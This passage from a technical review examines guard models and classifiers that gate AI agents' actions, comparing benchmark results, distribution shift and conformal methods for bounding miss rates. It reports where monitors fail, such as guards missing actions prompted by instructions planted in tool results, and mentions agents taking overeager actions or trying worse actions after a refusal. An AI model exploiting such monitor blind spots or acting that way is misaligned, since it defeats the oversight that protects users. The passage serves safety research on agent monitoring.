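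A control model that is equally unfamiliar with two tests helps distinguish the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. If it does much worse on one test, that test is probably harder. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the recall also helps. The resulting margin is 100 points for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe cases equally often. A low margin is ambiguous when a classifier flags almost everything or almost nothing, since it might do much better at another threshold.

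### Chat guards on agent runs

In January 2026, *AgentDoG* compared chat guard models against general language models on three sets of agent runs. R-Judge has 569 records of agents working in areas such as programming and web browsing. ASSE-Safety covers harm that agents cause by mistake, without an attacker. ATBench has 500 synthetic runs, half of them unsafe. The chat guards' training data was mostly single prompts and short conversations, so it lacked the format of agent runs and many of their risks.

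| Model | Recall on R-Judge | Recall on ASSE-Safety | Recall on ATBench | False-alarm rate on ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 1.0% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.0% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 5.5% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 46.4% | 24.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 56.4% | 27.8% | 16.4% | 0% |
| NemoGuard | 40.6% | 30.3% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
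| PolyGuard | 87.9% | 49.4% | 87.6% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 100% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B (general) | 62.4% | 33.1% | 52.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B (general) | 94.6% | 71.1% | 69.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 97.0% | 74.4% | 97.6% | 17.6% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 98.0% | 77.3% | 95.6% | 10.0% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. The comparison shows how badly the chat guards did on agent runs, but not how far their recall fell from its level on chat, because it includes no chat benchmark.

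*AgentDoG* plausibly suggests distribution shift as a cause, but the test procedure also put some guards at a disadvantage. ShieldGemma can read only 8,192 tokens at a time, too few for many runs. The researchers therefore cut each run into turns and called the run unsafe if ShieldGemma flagged any exchange between the user and the agent. They ignored its verdicts on exchanges between the agent and its tools, where much of the harm in an agent's run happens. This procedure partly explains ShieldGemma's recall of less than 10%.

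The definition of "unsafe" also differed. Qwen3Guard and LlamaGuard would be right, by their own definition, to call the agent's final message in the Zhang Wei example harmless, but ATBench's definition makes the whole run unsafe. The general models received a prompt with ATBench's definition, whereas most guard models ran with their own standard prompts.

A high threshold could explain why Qwen3Guard and both versions of LlamaGuard flagged few unsafe runs and no safe ones on ATBench. It cannot explain why NemoGuard flagged 41.2% of both the safe and the unsafe runs. It also does not explain Qwen3Guard's result on R-Judge, where only a quarter of the runs it flagged were unsafe. About half of all the runs were unsafe, so flagging runs at random would have given better precision.

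Model size could explain much of the gap between the chat guards and GPT-5.2 on ATBench, where GPT-5.2 has a margin of 80 points and LlamaGuard 4 has 16. Small general models also did poorly. Qwen3 4B has a margin of 23 points, and Llama 3.1 8B flagged 498 of the 500 runs. But AgentDoG 4B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 4B, has a margin of 86 points, so a small model can evidently do this task after training on the right kind of data with the right definition. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the definition.

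*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that guard performance depends on the kind of risk as well as the format. The paper tests chat guards on individual agent actions from two sources, one based on AgentHarm, in which users ask for harmful things, and the other on AgentDojo, in which tool results contain planted instructions. The scores are F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. LlamaGuard 3 scored 82.3 on the AgentHarm actions and 26.1 on the AgentDojo ones. Qwen3Guard scored 77.3 and 0.0, so it caught essentially none of the actions that followed planted instructions.

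Both sets consist of tool calls, so an unfamiliar format cannot be the main cause of the difference. On the AgentHarm actions, the chat guards had higher accuracy than GPT-5.4 (80% to 82%, compared with 69%). A harmful request looks much the same in a chat as in an agent's task, but ordinary chat moderation has no close equivalent to an action that is harmful only because a stranger's text prompted it.

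### How unfamiliar ATBench was to AgentDoG

None of the 2,292 tools in ATBench's library appears in AgentDoG's training data, which used about 10,000 other tools. On these new tools, AgentDoG 4B missed 4.4% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10.0% of safe ones. *AgentDoG* presents this as a test of whether the model generalises to unseen tools and contexts.

The test runs used new tools but came from the same pipeline as the training runs. For each run, the pipeline drew a source of risk, a way of failing and a type of harm from the same lists, planned a task around them, and used language models to generate the user's request, the agent's steps and the tools' replies. A guard model could learn the patterns in this pipeline's unsafe runs and do well on any tool that appears in them. The low error rates therefore apply to new tools in runs that otherwise resemble the training data.

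The general models may have had an advantage on ATBench too. Four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on the labels, and people reviewed the 227 runs on which the vote was not unanimous. The labels on the other 273 runs match the verdicts of all four models, so any of the four that is later tested is marked correct on those runs whenever it gives the same verdict again.

AgentDoG 4B missed 22.7% of the unsafe runs in ASSE-Safety, a benchmark from other researchers, which is about five times its miss rate on ATBench. GPT-5.2's miss rate rose even more, from 2.4% on ATBench to 25.6% on ASSE-Safety. ASSE-Safety is therefore probably harder, or its labels are more open to dispute, so the rise is only weak evidence that AgentDoG does worse on data unlike its training data.

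#### The larger ATBench

The same laboratory's follow-up, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), uses a larger version of ATBench with 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs. The January model's accuracy fell from 92.8% on the earlier set to 64.0% on this one. Its accuracy on R-Judge was 91.8% in both papers, so the model probably had not changed.

| Model | Recall, 500 runs | False alarms, 500 runs | Recall, 1,000 runs | False alarms, 1,000 runs |
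|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B | 95.6% | 10% | 88.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 18% | 79.3% | 41% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.6% | 0.4% | 63.8% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 0.8% | 71.0% | 18% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B | – | – | 80.3% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 87.1% | 40% |

AgentDoG 4B's false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 61%, a much larger change than in its miss rate. Most of this increase must come from the test rather than from a failure specific to AgentDoG, because Qwen3 235B's false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.4% to 45%, and nobody had fine-tuned that model on either set. The safe runs may look more suspicious, the labels may follow different standards, or the prompts may have changed.

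Familiarity may still have a smaller effect. AgentDoG 4B was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.2 on the smaller set and 5.0 points less accurate on the larger one. This would be expected if AgentDoG had benefited from knowing the smaller set's style, but GPT-5.2 had helped label that set, so neither model is a clean control.

The new model, AgentDoG 1.5 4B, has a margin of 45 points on the larger set, compared with 28 for its predecessor and 47 for GPT-5.4. It was trained on only about 1,000 examples selected from a much larger pool, and GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for each one.

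These examples are still close to the test because their pipeline builds on the one behind AgentDoG and ATBench, with more tools and stricter automatic checks, and uses the same three-part classification of risks. The improvement shows that better training data helps on tests built in a similar way. On R-Judge, which is more independent, the new model's accuracy was 92.2%, almost the same as its predecessor's.

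*AgentDoG 1.5* also tests its new model on runs in the formats of two real agents, Codex and OpenClaw. The model had 80.0% accuracy on the Codex runs and 84.0% on the OpenClaw runs, compared with 72.4% on ATBench. The laboratory had first given the model additional training on both formats, so the results show that a small model can adapt to a new agent after such training, although the paper describes them as robust generalisation across environments. The model's accuracy on a third agent without that training is unknown, and the reported figures do not distinguish between kinds of error.

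### From whole runs to single actions

A gate must judge an action before it happens, but AgentDoG was trained on finished runs. Zheng, Li and colleagues tested how well models trained to judge finished runs judge single actions, and the reverse. Their single-action results include Qwen3 4B, the model AgentDoG 4B was built from, and TS-Guard, which was designed for this task.

| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Margin |
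|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8% | 1.1% | 21 points |
| AgentDoG 4B | 1.2% | 73.5% | 25 points |
| TS-Guard | 25.3% | 5.6% | 69 points |

Before fine-tuning on whole runs, the model missed most unsafe actions. Fine-tuning made it block most safe actions and hardly changed how well it told safe from unsafe. A gate that used AgentDoG 4B in this way would block nearly three in four harmless actions. ShieldAgent, another guard model for agents, also had a high false-alarm rate, at 57.7%.

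AgentDoG's training data may explain the high false-alarm rate. Every agent run in the data contained a risk, such as an instruction planted in a tool's reply, and in the safe runs the agent noticed the risk and dealt with it. A model could learn from this to call a run unsafe unless it contains a defence. In an unfinished run, the agent may not have had to defend itself yet, so the model could mistake a harmless action for the start of an unsafe run. Nobody has tested this explanation.

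TS-Guard's result is not a fair comparison, because it comes from the same project as the benchmark. According to *ToolSafe* (2026), TS-Guard judges before each tool call whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party and whether the call is safe. The safety judgment has three possible values, so a tester has to decide whether the middle one counts as a block. That decision can change both error rates for the same model.

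TS-Guard did much worse on whole runs, with an F1 of 21.8 on ATBench compared with 83.5 on the AgentDojo actions. Some of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of ATBench, because GPT-5.4's F1 also dropped, from 90.3 to 69.8. But TS-Guard's F1 dropped by about three times as many points. Together with AgentDoG's result in the other direction, this is fairly good evidence that training a guard model to judge single actions does not transfer well to judging whole runs, or the reverse.

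#### How much depends on the threshold

Zheng, Li and colleagues built StepGuard to judge both unfinished and finished runs. They trained it on groups of four related runs. One contains an unsafe action, two share its beginning but continue safely, and the fourth uses the same tools for a harmless task. Adding the harmless runs raised F1 on the AgentHarm actions from 69.2 to 75.2, presumably because the model could no longer treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

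They also tried several ways of balancing the two kinds of error during training.

| Training method | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.7% | 8.9% | 30.7% |
| Fine-tuning with more safe examples | 81.4% | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with fixed weights | 81.8% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with adaptive weights | 82.2% | 13.6% | 21.6% |

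The miss rate varies from 8.9% to 23.8% and the false-alarm rate from 14.6% to 30.7%, while the margin stays between 60 and 65 points. These models are about equally good at telling safe from unsafe actions and differ mainly in how readily they flag actions. Comparing only the miss rates of the first two would wrongly suggest that one is far better than the other. So a 15-point difference in miss rate is weak evidence of distribution shift unless the false-alarm rate is also known.

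StepGuard also interfered with harmless work more in some environments than in others. In AgentDojo and a similar benchmark called AgentDyn, it reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by an average of 2.8 points. In AgentHarm, it reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. The agent model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B throughout, so the difference comes from the tasks or from how StepGuard judged them. Harmless AgentHarm tasks resemble harmful ones, which probably makes false alarms more likely.

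### An injection detector applied to actions

Most of the chat guards erred by missing unsafe runs. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports the opposite error, in which another text classifier flagged safe actions. Fokou's software, OpenParallax, checks each action against fixed policies, then with a set of patterns and a small language model, DeBERTa, and in some cases with a larger language model. DeBERTa was trained to recognise prompt injections in text, but here it received the content of actions, such as a file to write or an email to send.

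Fokou tested the system on 50 legitimate actions from everyday development work and 280 harmful ones. In the strictest setting, where DeBERTa checked every type of action, the system blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones, a false-alarm rate of 36%. DeBERTa caused 14 of these false alarms, labelling each action an injection with a confidence of 1.00. The larger model blocked the other four because it lacked context.

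An untuned threshold cannot explain the 14 false alarms. The system blocks an action when DeBERTa's confidence is at least 0.85, and raising that threshold to 0.99 would not have prevented any of them. Fokou attributes them to a domain mismatch, which is convincing, although the task changed as well as the input. DeBERTa was trained to detect injections in text, whereas a gate must detect harmful actions. Fokou does not report DeBERTa's false-alarm rate on ordinary text, so the size of the increase is unknown.

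The default setting avoids the problem by using the larger model instead of DeBERTa to judge seven types of action, including writing files and sending emails. With this setting, the system blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions and let through 3 of the 280 harmful ones, a miss rate of 1.1%.

Both figures would probably be worse on new actions. Fokou added rules and 17 patterns after early tests revealed gaps, and the list of exceptions covers the types of action on which DeBERTa had raised false alarms. Even if the 50 legitimate actions were new and independent, zero false alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

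### Why random splits hide shift

Researchers often split their examples at random, for instance training on 80% and testing on the other 20%. This gives a sound estimate of the error rate on more examples of the same kind, but almost no information about new kinds. If a dataset has 100 examples for each tool, a random split will put examples of every tool in both parts.

Related examples make the problem worse when they are split between training and test data. StepGuard's runs come in groups of four. If 80% of the runs were assigned to training at random, regardless of group, a test run would have at least one of its three relatives in the training data about 99% of the time ($1 - 0.2^3$). The model could then recognise a scenario it had seen in training. Keeping each group together prevents this, and holding out whole tools, websites or kinds of risk is a stricter test.

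Let $w_g$ be the share of risky actions that belong to group $g$. Let $m_g$ be the miss rate on that group when the training data include other examples from it, and $m_g^*$ the miss rate when they include none. A random split estimates the first of these averages, and testing on each group in turn after leaving it out of training estimates the second:

$$\text{random split: } \sum_g w_g m_g \qquad\qquad \text{held-out groups: } \sum_g w_g m_g^*.$$

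A guard model in use usually checks actions on both familiar and new tools, so its overall miss rate falls between its rates on each. If the miss rate is 5% on familiar tools and 30% on new ones, and new tools account for a tenth of risky actions, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. Testing on a random split would have given 5% and wouldn't have shown the 30% miss rate on new tools.

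Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show how much the choice of split can matter, although they studied routers rather than classifiers of actions. A router chooses which of several language models should answer a request. It is worth having only if it leads to less harm than always using the best single model. Some researchers identify the best model from the test results, which nobody could do before deployment. Bhatti and Vaddina compared that model with the one that had looked best on the training data.

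On HELM Safety, a benchmark of harmful requests, harm was the share of requests that received a harmful answer. Under random splits, the model chosen with hindsight caused 0.003 less harm than the one chosen in advance when the choice was between two models, and 0.030 less when it was among 44. When whole categories of request were held out, these gaps were 0.045 and 0.113.

The gap grows because the safest model for one category may not be the safest for another. For each held-out part of the data, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, but the model that had looked best on the other categories gave them 11.3% of the time. The router beat the hindsight choice at every pool size under random splits, but at none when whole categories were held out.

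The size of this effect varies. On AgentDojo, holding out whole groups of tasks made the gap seven to nine times as large. Bhatti and Vaddina also tested seven other safety datasets, chosen by rules fixed in advance, and only three passed their preregistered statistical test. These numbers do not transfer to action classifiers, but developers can easily make the same mistake when evaluating one. A developer who picks the best of 44 thresholds or prompts on the test data will report a lower error rate than they could have achieved by choosing in advance, and random splits will make the practice look harmless.

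### Holding out kinds of risk and websites

Zheng, Li and colleagues trained two versions of StepGuard on the same number of examples. One version's examples covered all eight sources of risk in ATBench. The other's covered only harmful user requests and instructions planted in outside content, leaving out six sources that include corrupted tool results and the agent's own mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy on the two sources | Accuracy on the other six |
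|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Trained on two sources | 76.3% | 74.9% |
| Trained on all eight | 82.2% | 76.8% |

The model trained on two of the eight sources was only 1.9 points less accurate on the other six than the model trained on all eight. This is encouraging, but the gap does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar risks. The model trained on two sources was also 5.9 points less accurate on those two, even though it had more examples of them, so variety in the training data seems to have improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar sources. The training runs also followed ATBench's classification of risks, as AgentDoG's did, and accuracy alone does not show whether misses increased.

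*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test, with real websites and human labels. Annotators explored 193 websites and labelled 4,939 possible actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. For example, adding an item to a cart is low-risk, and posting a public review is high-risk. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,982 actions from 115 sites and tested it on four sets that were unfamiliar to different degrees.

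| Test set | What was new | Miss rate on high-risk actions | Accuracy over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the particular actions | 16.8% | 86.7% |
| New websites | The sites, from familiar domains | 9.8% | 87.8% |
| Rarely visited websites | The sites, which get little traffic | 14.0% | 84.6% |
| New domains | All social and entertainment sites | 33.2% | 75.2% |

A high-risk action counts as missed here if the model gave it any lower label. A gate that also stopped actions labeled low-risk would catch some of these.

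The model did not perform measurably worse on new websites, but its miss rate doubled on new domains. The percentages imply about 119 high-risk actions in the random split and 247 in the new domains, which gives 95% intervals for the miss rate of 11.2% to 24.5% and 27.6% to 39.3%, respectively. The true intervals are wider because actions from the same site are related, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The rarely visited sites contributed only about 50 high-risk actions, too few to establish that they were as easy as the rest.

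The labels, the model and its threshold stayed the same across the four sets, so the increase must come from the actions. Some of it could arise because the new actions are harder to classify, regardless of training. Zheng, Liao and colleagues also tested general models without WebGuard training, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Across ten tests of these models, the miss rate averaged 7 percentage points higher on the new domains than on the random split, compared with 16 points higher for the fine-tuned model. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the fine-tuned model's increase is due to the shift and the rest to harder actions.

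The model often judged a button by its wording, which may explain why it did not transfer better. For example, it called a click on "Checkout" high-risk when the click only opened the next page. Such shortcuts may work on shopping sites but fail on social ones, where clicking "Share" could publish something to thousands of people.

The annotation method may also make the model look better on familiar sites. Annotators recorded the actions on a page that would change something, and every other action counted as safe by default. If they overlooked a risky action, the model would be marked wrong for warning about it and right for not warning.

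The result for new domains is the clearest case here of distribution shift raising a miss rate, but it comes from only two held-out domains, social and entertainment. Banking or healthcare sites could differ more from the training sites, so the miss rate on them could be higher than the 33.2% measured on those two.

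## Bounding the miss rate when inputs change

The fine-tuned WebGuard model missed high-risk actions twice as often on new kinds of website as on familiar ones. Developers can't test a classifier on every workload it will meet, but they can choose its threshold with a method that limits the miss rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) introduced one such method, which works with any classifier that scores actions by risk. The limit is guaranteed only while new risky actions come from the same distribution as the test examples, so distribution shift removes the guarantee. Several methods correct for shift, but each requires information that the people running an agent may not have.

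### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

For a gate that stops actions with high risk scores, the method has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ risky actions that played no part in training or tuning the classifier. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a target miss rate $\alpha$.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of the $n$ actions the gate would let through.
4. Use the least strict threshold for which

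$$\frac{\text{misses} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The chance that the gate misses the next risky action is then at most $\alpha$.

With 9 misses among Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, the fraction is 10/53, so the method certifies a miss rate of at most 18.9%. A target of 15% would allow only 6 misses, so the developer would need a stricter threshold. Even with no misses, the fraction is 1/53, so no threshold can certify a rate below 1.9% with 52 examples. Certifying 1% requires at least 99 examples, and certifying 0.1% requires at least 999.

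This is only an illustration, because Anthropic tuned the first stage of its classifier on the same 52 actions. The classifier also outputs yes or no, so it has no score to set a threshold on.

The method adds 1 to the misses because it treats the next risky action as a miss. Suppose we add that action to the 52 others and find the least strict threshold that misses at most 10 of the 53. If the actions are in random order, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 53, so its chance of being missed is at most 10/53. The developer can't find this threshold, because the new action hasn't happened yet. But any threshold that misses at most 9 of the original 52 also misses at most 10 of the 53, so the threshold the developer does use is at least as strict and no more likely to miss the new action.

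The proof requires exchangeable data, which means that every order of the 53 actions is equally likely. This holds when the actions are drawn independently from one distribution, but not when a payroll transfer follows 52 overeager coding actions.

The proof also requires that a stricter threshold never adds a miss. This is true of single actions but can fail for whole tasks, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something worse that gets through. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without this assumption. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires that adding or removing one example barely changes the risk of the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that when one of $m$ thresholds is chosen using $n$ examples, the risk can exceed the target by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$.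 For 100 thresholds and 52 examples, that expression is about 0.3, which would make most targets meaningless. With 5,000 examples, it is about 0.03.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 18.9% is an average over both the calibration set and the new action, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Suppose many developers each collected 52 risky actions and used the method with a target of 18.9%. If no two actions had the same score, the true miss rates of their gates would average 18.9%. About 47% of the gates would have a higher rate, and about 5% would exceed 28%.

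A company that calibrates one gate may want to be confident about that gate's miss rate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter version that accepts a threshold only if the upper confidence limit on its miss rate is within the target. For 9 misses in 52, the one-sided 95% limit is about 28%. Conformal risk control doesn't provide this confidence about a single gate, so it can certify 1% from 99 examples with no misses, while the earlier formula required 299. A gate with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would have a 37% chance of catching all 99.

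The guarantee also averages over kinds of risky action, so the miss rate for a rare kind can be high even when the overall rate is low. Rahman and colleagues show this for the separate fields of a tool call. An agent paying an invoice may properly take the amount from an email, but text in the email shouldn't change which account receives the money. Recipients, accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of the target fields.

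Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of field. This also protects against a change in the mix of types, but each type needs enough examples. Credentials appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set, far too few to certify a 1% miss rate, so they had to group credentials with other high-risk fields. *ReCIRC* (2026) tries to adapt the limit to each input by estimating its risk. If those estimates are poor, the guarantee still holds on average, but the method may not meet the target for particular inputs.

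The calibration examples determine which rate the method limits. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. It calibrates on all proposed actions, including harmless ones, and limits the share of proposals that are harmful and run anyway. If 20 in 10,000 proposed actions are risky, a gate that allows everything keeps that share under 1% while missing every risky action. Calibrating only on risky actions limits the miss rate, and that limit still holds if risky actions become more or less common, as long as the mix of kinds stays the same.

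### Repairs for distribution shift

If the inputs change and the threshold stays the same, the miss rate can exceed the target by up to the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions of risky actions. Rahman and colleagues found a much smaller increase when they gradually made their detector less reliable. With a fixed threshold for each type of field, the miss rate stayed within the 2% target until the distance reached about 0.41, where the bound allows a miss rate of 43%. This result is encouraging but covers only one kind of shift, while the bound holds for all kinds.

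| Repair | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating again | Labelled examples from the new setting | Time and labelling, with no guarantee until they are done |
| Weighting old examples | How much the frequency of each kind of action has changed | Fewer effective examples |
| Updating during use | A correct verdict on each action soon after it is proposed | Referring everything until enough evidence accumulates |
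| Checking possible situations | A list that includes the true situation | Extra checks before acting |

#### Weighting old examples

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) proposed weighting each calibration example by its density ratio, the probability of that input in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. Examples that have become more common therefore count more. The paper developed this weighting for conformal prediction, a related method, but it also works for conformal risk control.

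Suppose a calibration set contains 90 data leaks and 10 force-pushes, and a gate misses one of each. Without weights, the method certifies 3/101, or 3.0%. If the two kinds then become equally common, each leak gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each force-push a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The condition becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\text{miss}_i + w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \le \alpha,$$

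where $\text{miss}_i$ is 1 if the gate misses example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the action that the gate is about to judge. The left side is 6.1% if that action is a leak and 10.1% if it is a force-push.

The rate is higher partly because force-pushes are harder to catch, and partly because ten examples now supply half of the evidence. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes weighting as a reduction in sample size that makes the results less reliable. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is

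$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 36 here, down from 100. Some theoretical bounds are much more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group of inputs becomes about 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. A bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller, and the paper derives sharper ones.

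Weighting requires three assumptions. The ratio of each input's frequency in the new setting to its frequency in the old one must be known, as *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds that every new input must have been possible in the old setting, and that the probability of each label given the input must stay the same. Calls to a payroll tool that did not exist in the old setting violate the second assumption, because there are no old examples to weight. A script that is equally common at two companies, but resets a test database at one and the production database at the other, violates the third. Its weight is 1, so weighting does not correct for the change in its label.

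CORA estimates its weights by comparing how often each app appears in the calibration set and in unlabelled logs. Unlabelled logs are enough because CORA's limit covers all actions. A limit on the miss rate would require knowing how often each app appears among risky actions, which unlabelled logs don't show. CORA also caps extreme weights so that one rare app cannot dominate the result, but the capped weights no longer match the actual shift.

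#### Updating during use

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, adjust the threshold while the system runs. Their method is for specialist language models that keep learning after deployment, such as a hospital's question-answering assistant. A rule-based verifier checks each answer, and the hospital wants at most a share $\alpha$ of released answers to fail the check.

The method works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that a threshold is safe. If $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, the gambler's money changes as follows:

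- after a released answer that passes the check, it grows by a factor of $1 + \lambda\alpha$;
- after a released answer that fails, it shrinks by a factor of $1 - \lambda(1-\alpha)$;
- if the threshold would have withheld the answer, it stays the same.

If the threshold's true failure rate is $\alpha$ or more, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's total ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$, so a total that high is strong evidence that the threshold is safe. The method runs one such bet for each of 15 thresholds, requires a higher total from each because it tests so many, and uses the least strict threshold that has passed. It releases nothing until a threshold passes.

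With a 5% limit, a fixed bet of 0.5 and a single threshold, each pass multiplies the total by 1.025. Reaching 20, which corresponds to $\delta = 5\%$, takes 122 passes in a row. One failure nearly halves the total, so recovering from it takes about 26 more passes.

This evidence is valid at every moment, so people can check it as often as they like. Many earlier online methods control only the long-run average, which is a poor guarantee for irreversible actions because a gate could perform badly for its first thousand decisions and make up for it later. Khosravi and Huo's limit includes an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks as the number of released answers grows. The allowance must be at least as large as the actual drift, so someone has to know how fast the inputs can change.

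Across eight benchmarks, the paper's method was the only one of ten that stayed within its limit and still released answers in every setting. The tests used answers from specialist models, and agent actions would be harder. A verifier can look up a dosage immediately, but a user may not discover a wrongly deleted branch for weeks. If software could quickly and correctly label every proposed action as safe or risky, the gate could use it instead of a classifier.

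The method also limits the share of *allowed* actions that are risky, which is easy to keep low when risky actions are rare. If 0.2% of actions are risky, a useful limit might be 0.1%. Certifying that limit takes at least 2,995 allowed actions in a row without a failure, even with the largest possible bet. The earlier formula gave the same number for an ordinary test.

#### Checking possible situations

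A sound classifier that lacks a relevant fact has to assume the worst. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) relaxes this rule by ignoring situations that the evidence makes sufficiently implausible. Its controller acts only if the action is safe in every remaining situation, which the paper calls a possible world.

In their example, an agent's memory lists a directory as disposable and an email address as an approved recipient. Both entries may be out of date. The controller considers three worlds:

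1. Both entries are still correct, so deleting the directory and sending the email are both safe.
2. The directory now holds shared results, so deleting it is unsafe.
3. The address is no longer valid, so sending the email is unsafe.

If all three worlds remain plausible, the controller allows neither action. It can check who owns the directory to rule out the second world and look up the recipient to rule out the third. It chooses the checks that remove the most obstacles to acting with the least effort. If no check would help enough, it postpones the decision or passes it to a person.

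Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the controller wrongly discards the true world, and $\beta$ the chance that nobody put it on the list in the first place. The chance of an unsafe action is then at most

$$\beta + (1-\beta)\alpha \le \alpha + \beta.$$

Calibration controls $\alpha$ but not $\beta$, the probability that the list omits the true world. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 10%, the upper bound on the miss rate is 14.5%. A distribution shift can easily increase $\beta$, for example when a new tool has an effect that nobody considered.

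Akewar and Ranjan tested the controller in a simulator with $\alpha = 5\%$.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Act only if safe in every plausible world, with no checks | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| The same, with chosen checks | 2.6% | 97.4% |

The chosen checks hardly changed the rate of unsafe actions but more than doubled the share of tasks completed. One random check did nearly as well, so much of the benefit probably comes from checking anything at all. The simulator always put the true world on the list, so $\beta$ was zero. Akewar and Ranjan present the test as a proof of concept, and it does not estimate $\beta$ for a real agent.

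Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) include a similar term in their bound for groups of language models that debate a question before answering (*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*). Their system summarises each debate in two numbers, and the term covers any relevant information lost in that summary. They set the term to 2% in their experiments and checked whether the results were consistent with that value, but they note that such checks cannot prove it is correct.

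### Ruling out the gate that refers everything

A gate that sends every action to a person has no misses, so it satisfies every limit described so far. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice. Rahman and colleagues tested their method on attacks that their detector could barely recognise. After recalibration, the violation rate was 0.04%, below the 2% limit, but the gate changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

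Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, addresses this by requiring a minimum amount of automation. Let $R$ be the share of all cases that the system decides automatically and gets wrong, $A$ the share it decides automatically, and $Q$ the error rate among those. Then $R = AQ$. If $R$ is at most 5% and $A$ is at least 80%, it follows that

$$Q = \frac{R}{A} \le \frac{0.05}{0.80} = 6.25\%.$$

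The system also decides at least 80% − 5% = 75% of all cases automatically and correctly. Without the 80% minimum, a system could automate 5% of cases, get every one wrong and still satisfy the 5% limit. Similarly, at a 1% setting, the formula in *CORA* (Feng et al.) limits harmful autonomous actions to 1% of all *proposed* actions, although *CORA* says the limit is 1% of autonomous ones. If the gate ran only a tenth of the proposals, up to 10% of the actions it ran could be harmful.

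The automation rate also needs a margin for sampling error. Li subtracts $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ from the rate observed in $m$ cases. For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a system would have to automate about 84% of the sample to certify 80%.

A system can also appear to improve by merging categories. Li shows that every classifier error becomes a wrong automatic decision, a case referred to a person, or a mistake that the chosen categories hide. If a risk classifier's report combines R2 and R3 into "needs approval", the error rate no longer includes confusion between those levels.

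Li tested the approach on alerts about network attacks, where software has to name the technique the attacker used. In 65 of 72 configurations, the rate of wrong automatic decisions stayed within the target in all five random splits of the data. At a 5% target, the systems correctly automated 83.4% of alerts on average.

An action gate needs a different requirement because risky actions are so rare. Allowing all 10,000 actions in the earlier example gives an error rate of 0.2% with full automation, which easily meets the requirement in Li's example. A better requirement would limit the miss rate to, say, 5% and have the gate allow at least 80% of harmless actions. Neither allowing everything nor referring everything would meet both conditions. If a gate did meet both, at most about 1 in 8,000 allowed actions would be risky.

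### Can repeated decisions stay safe?

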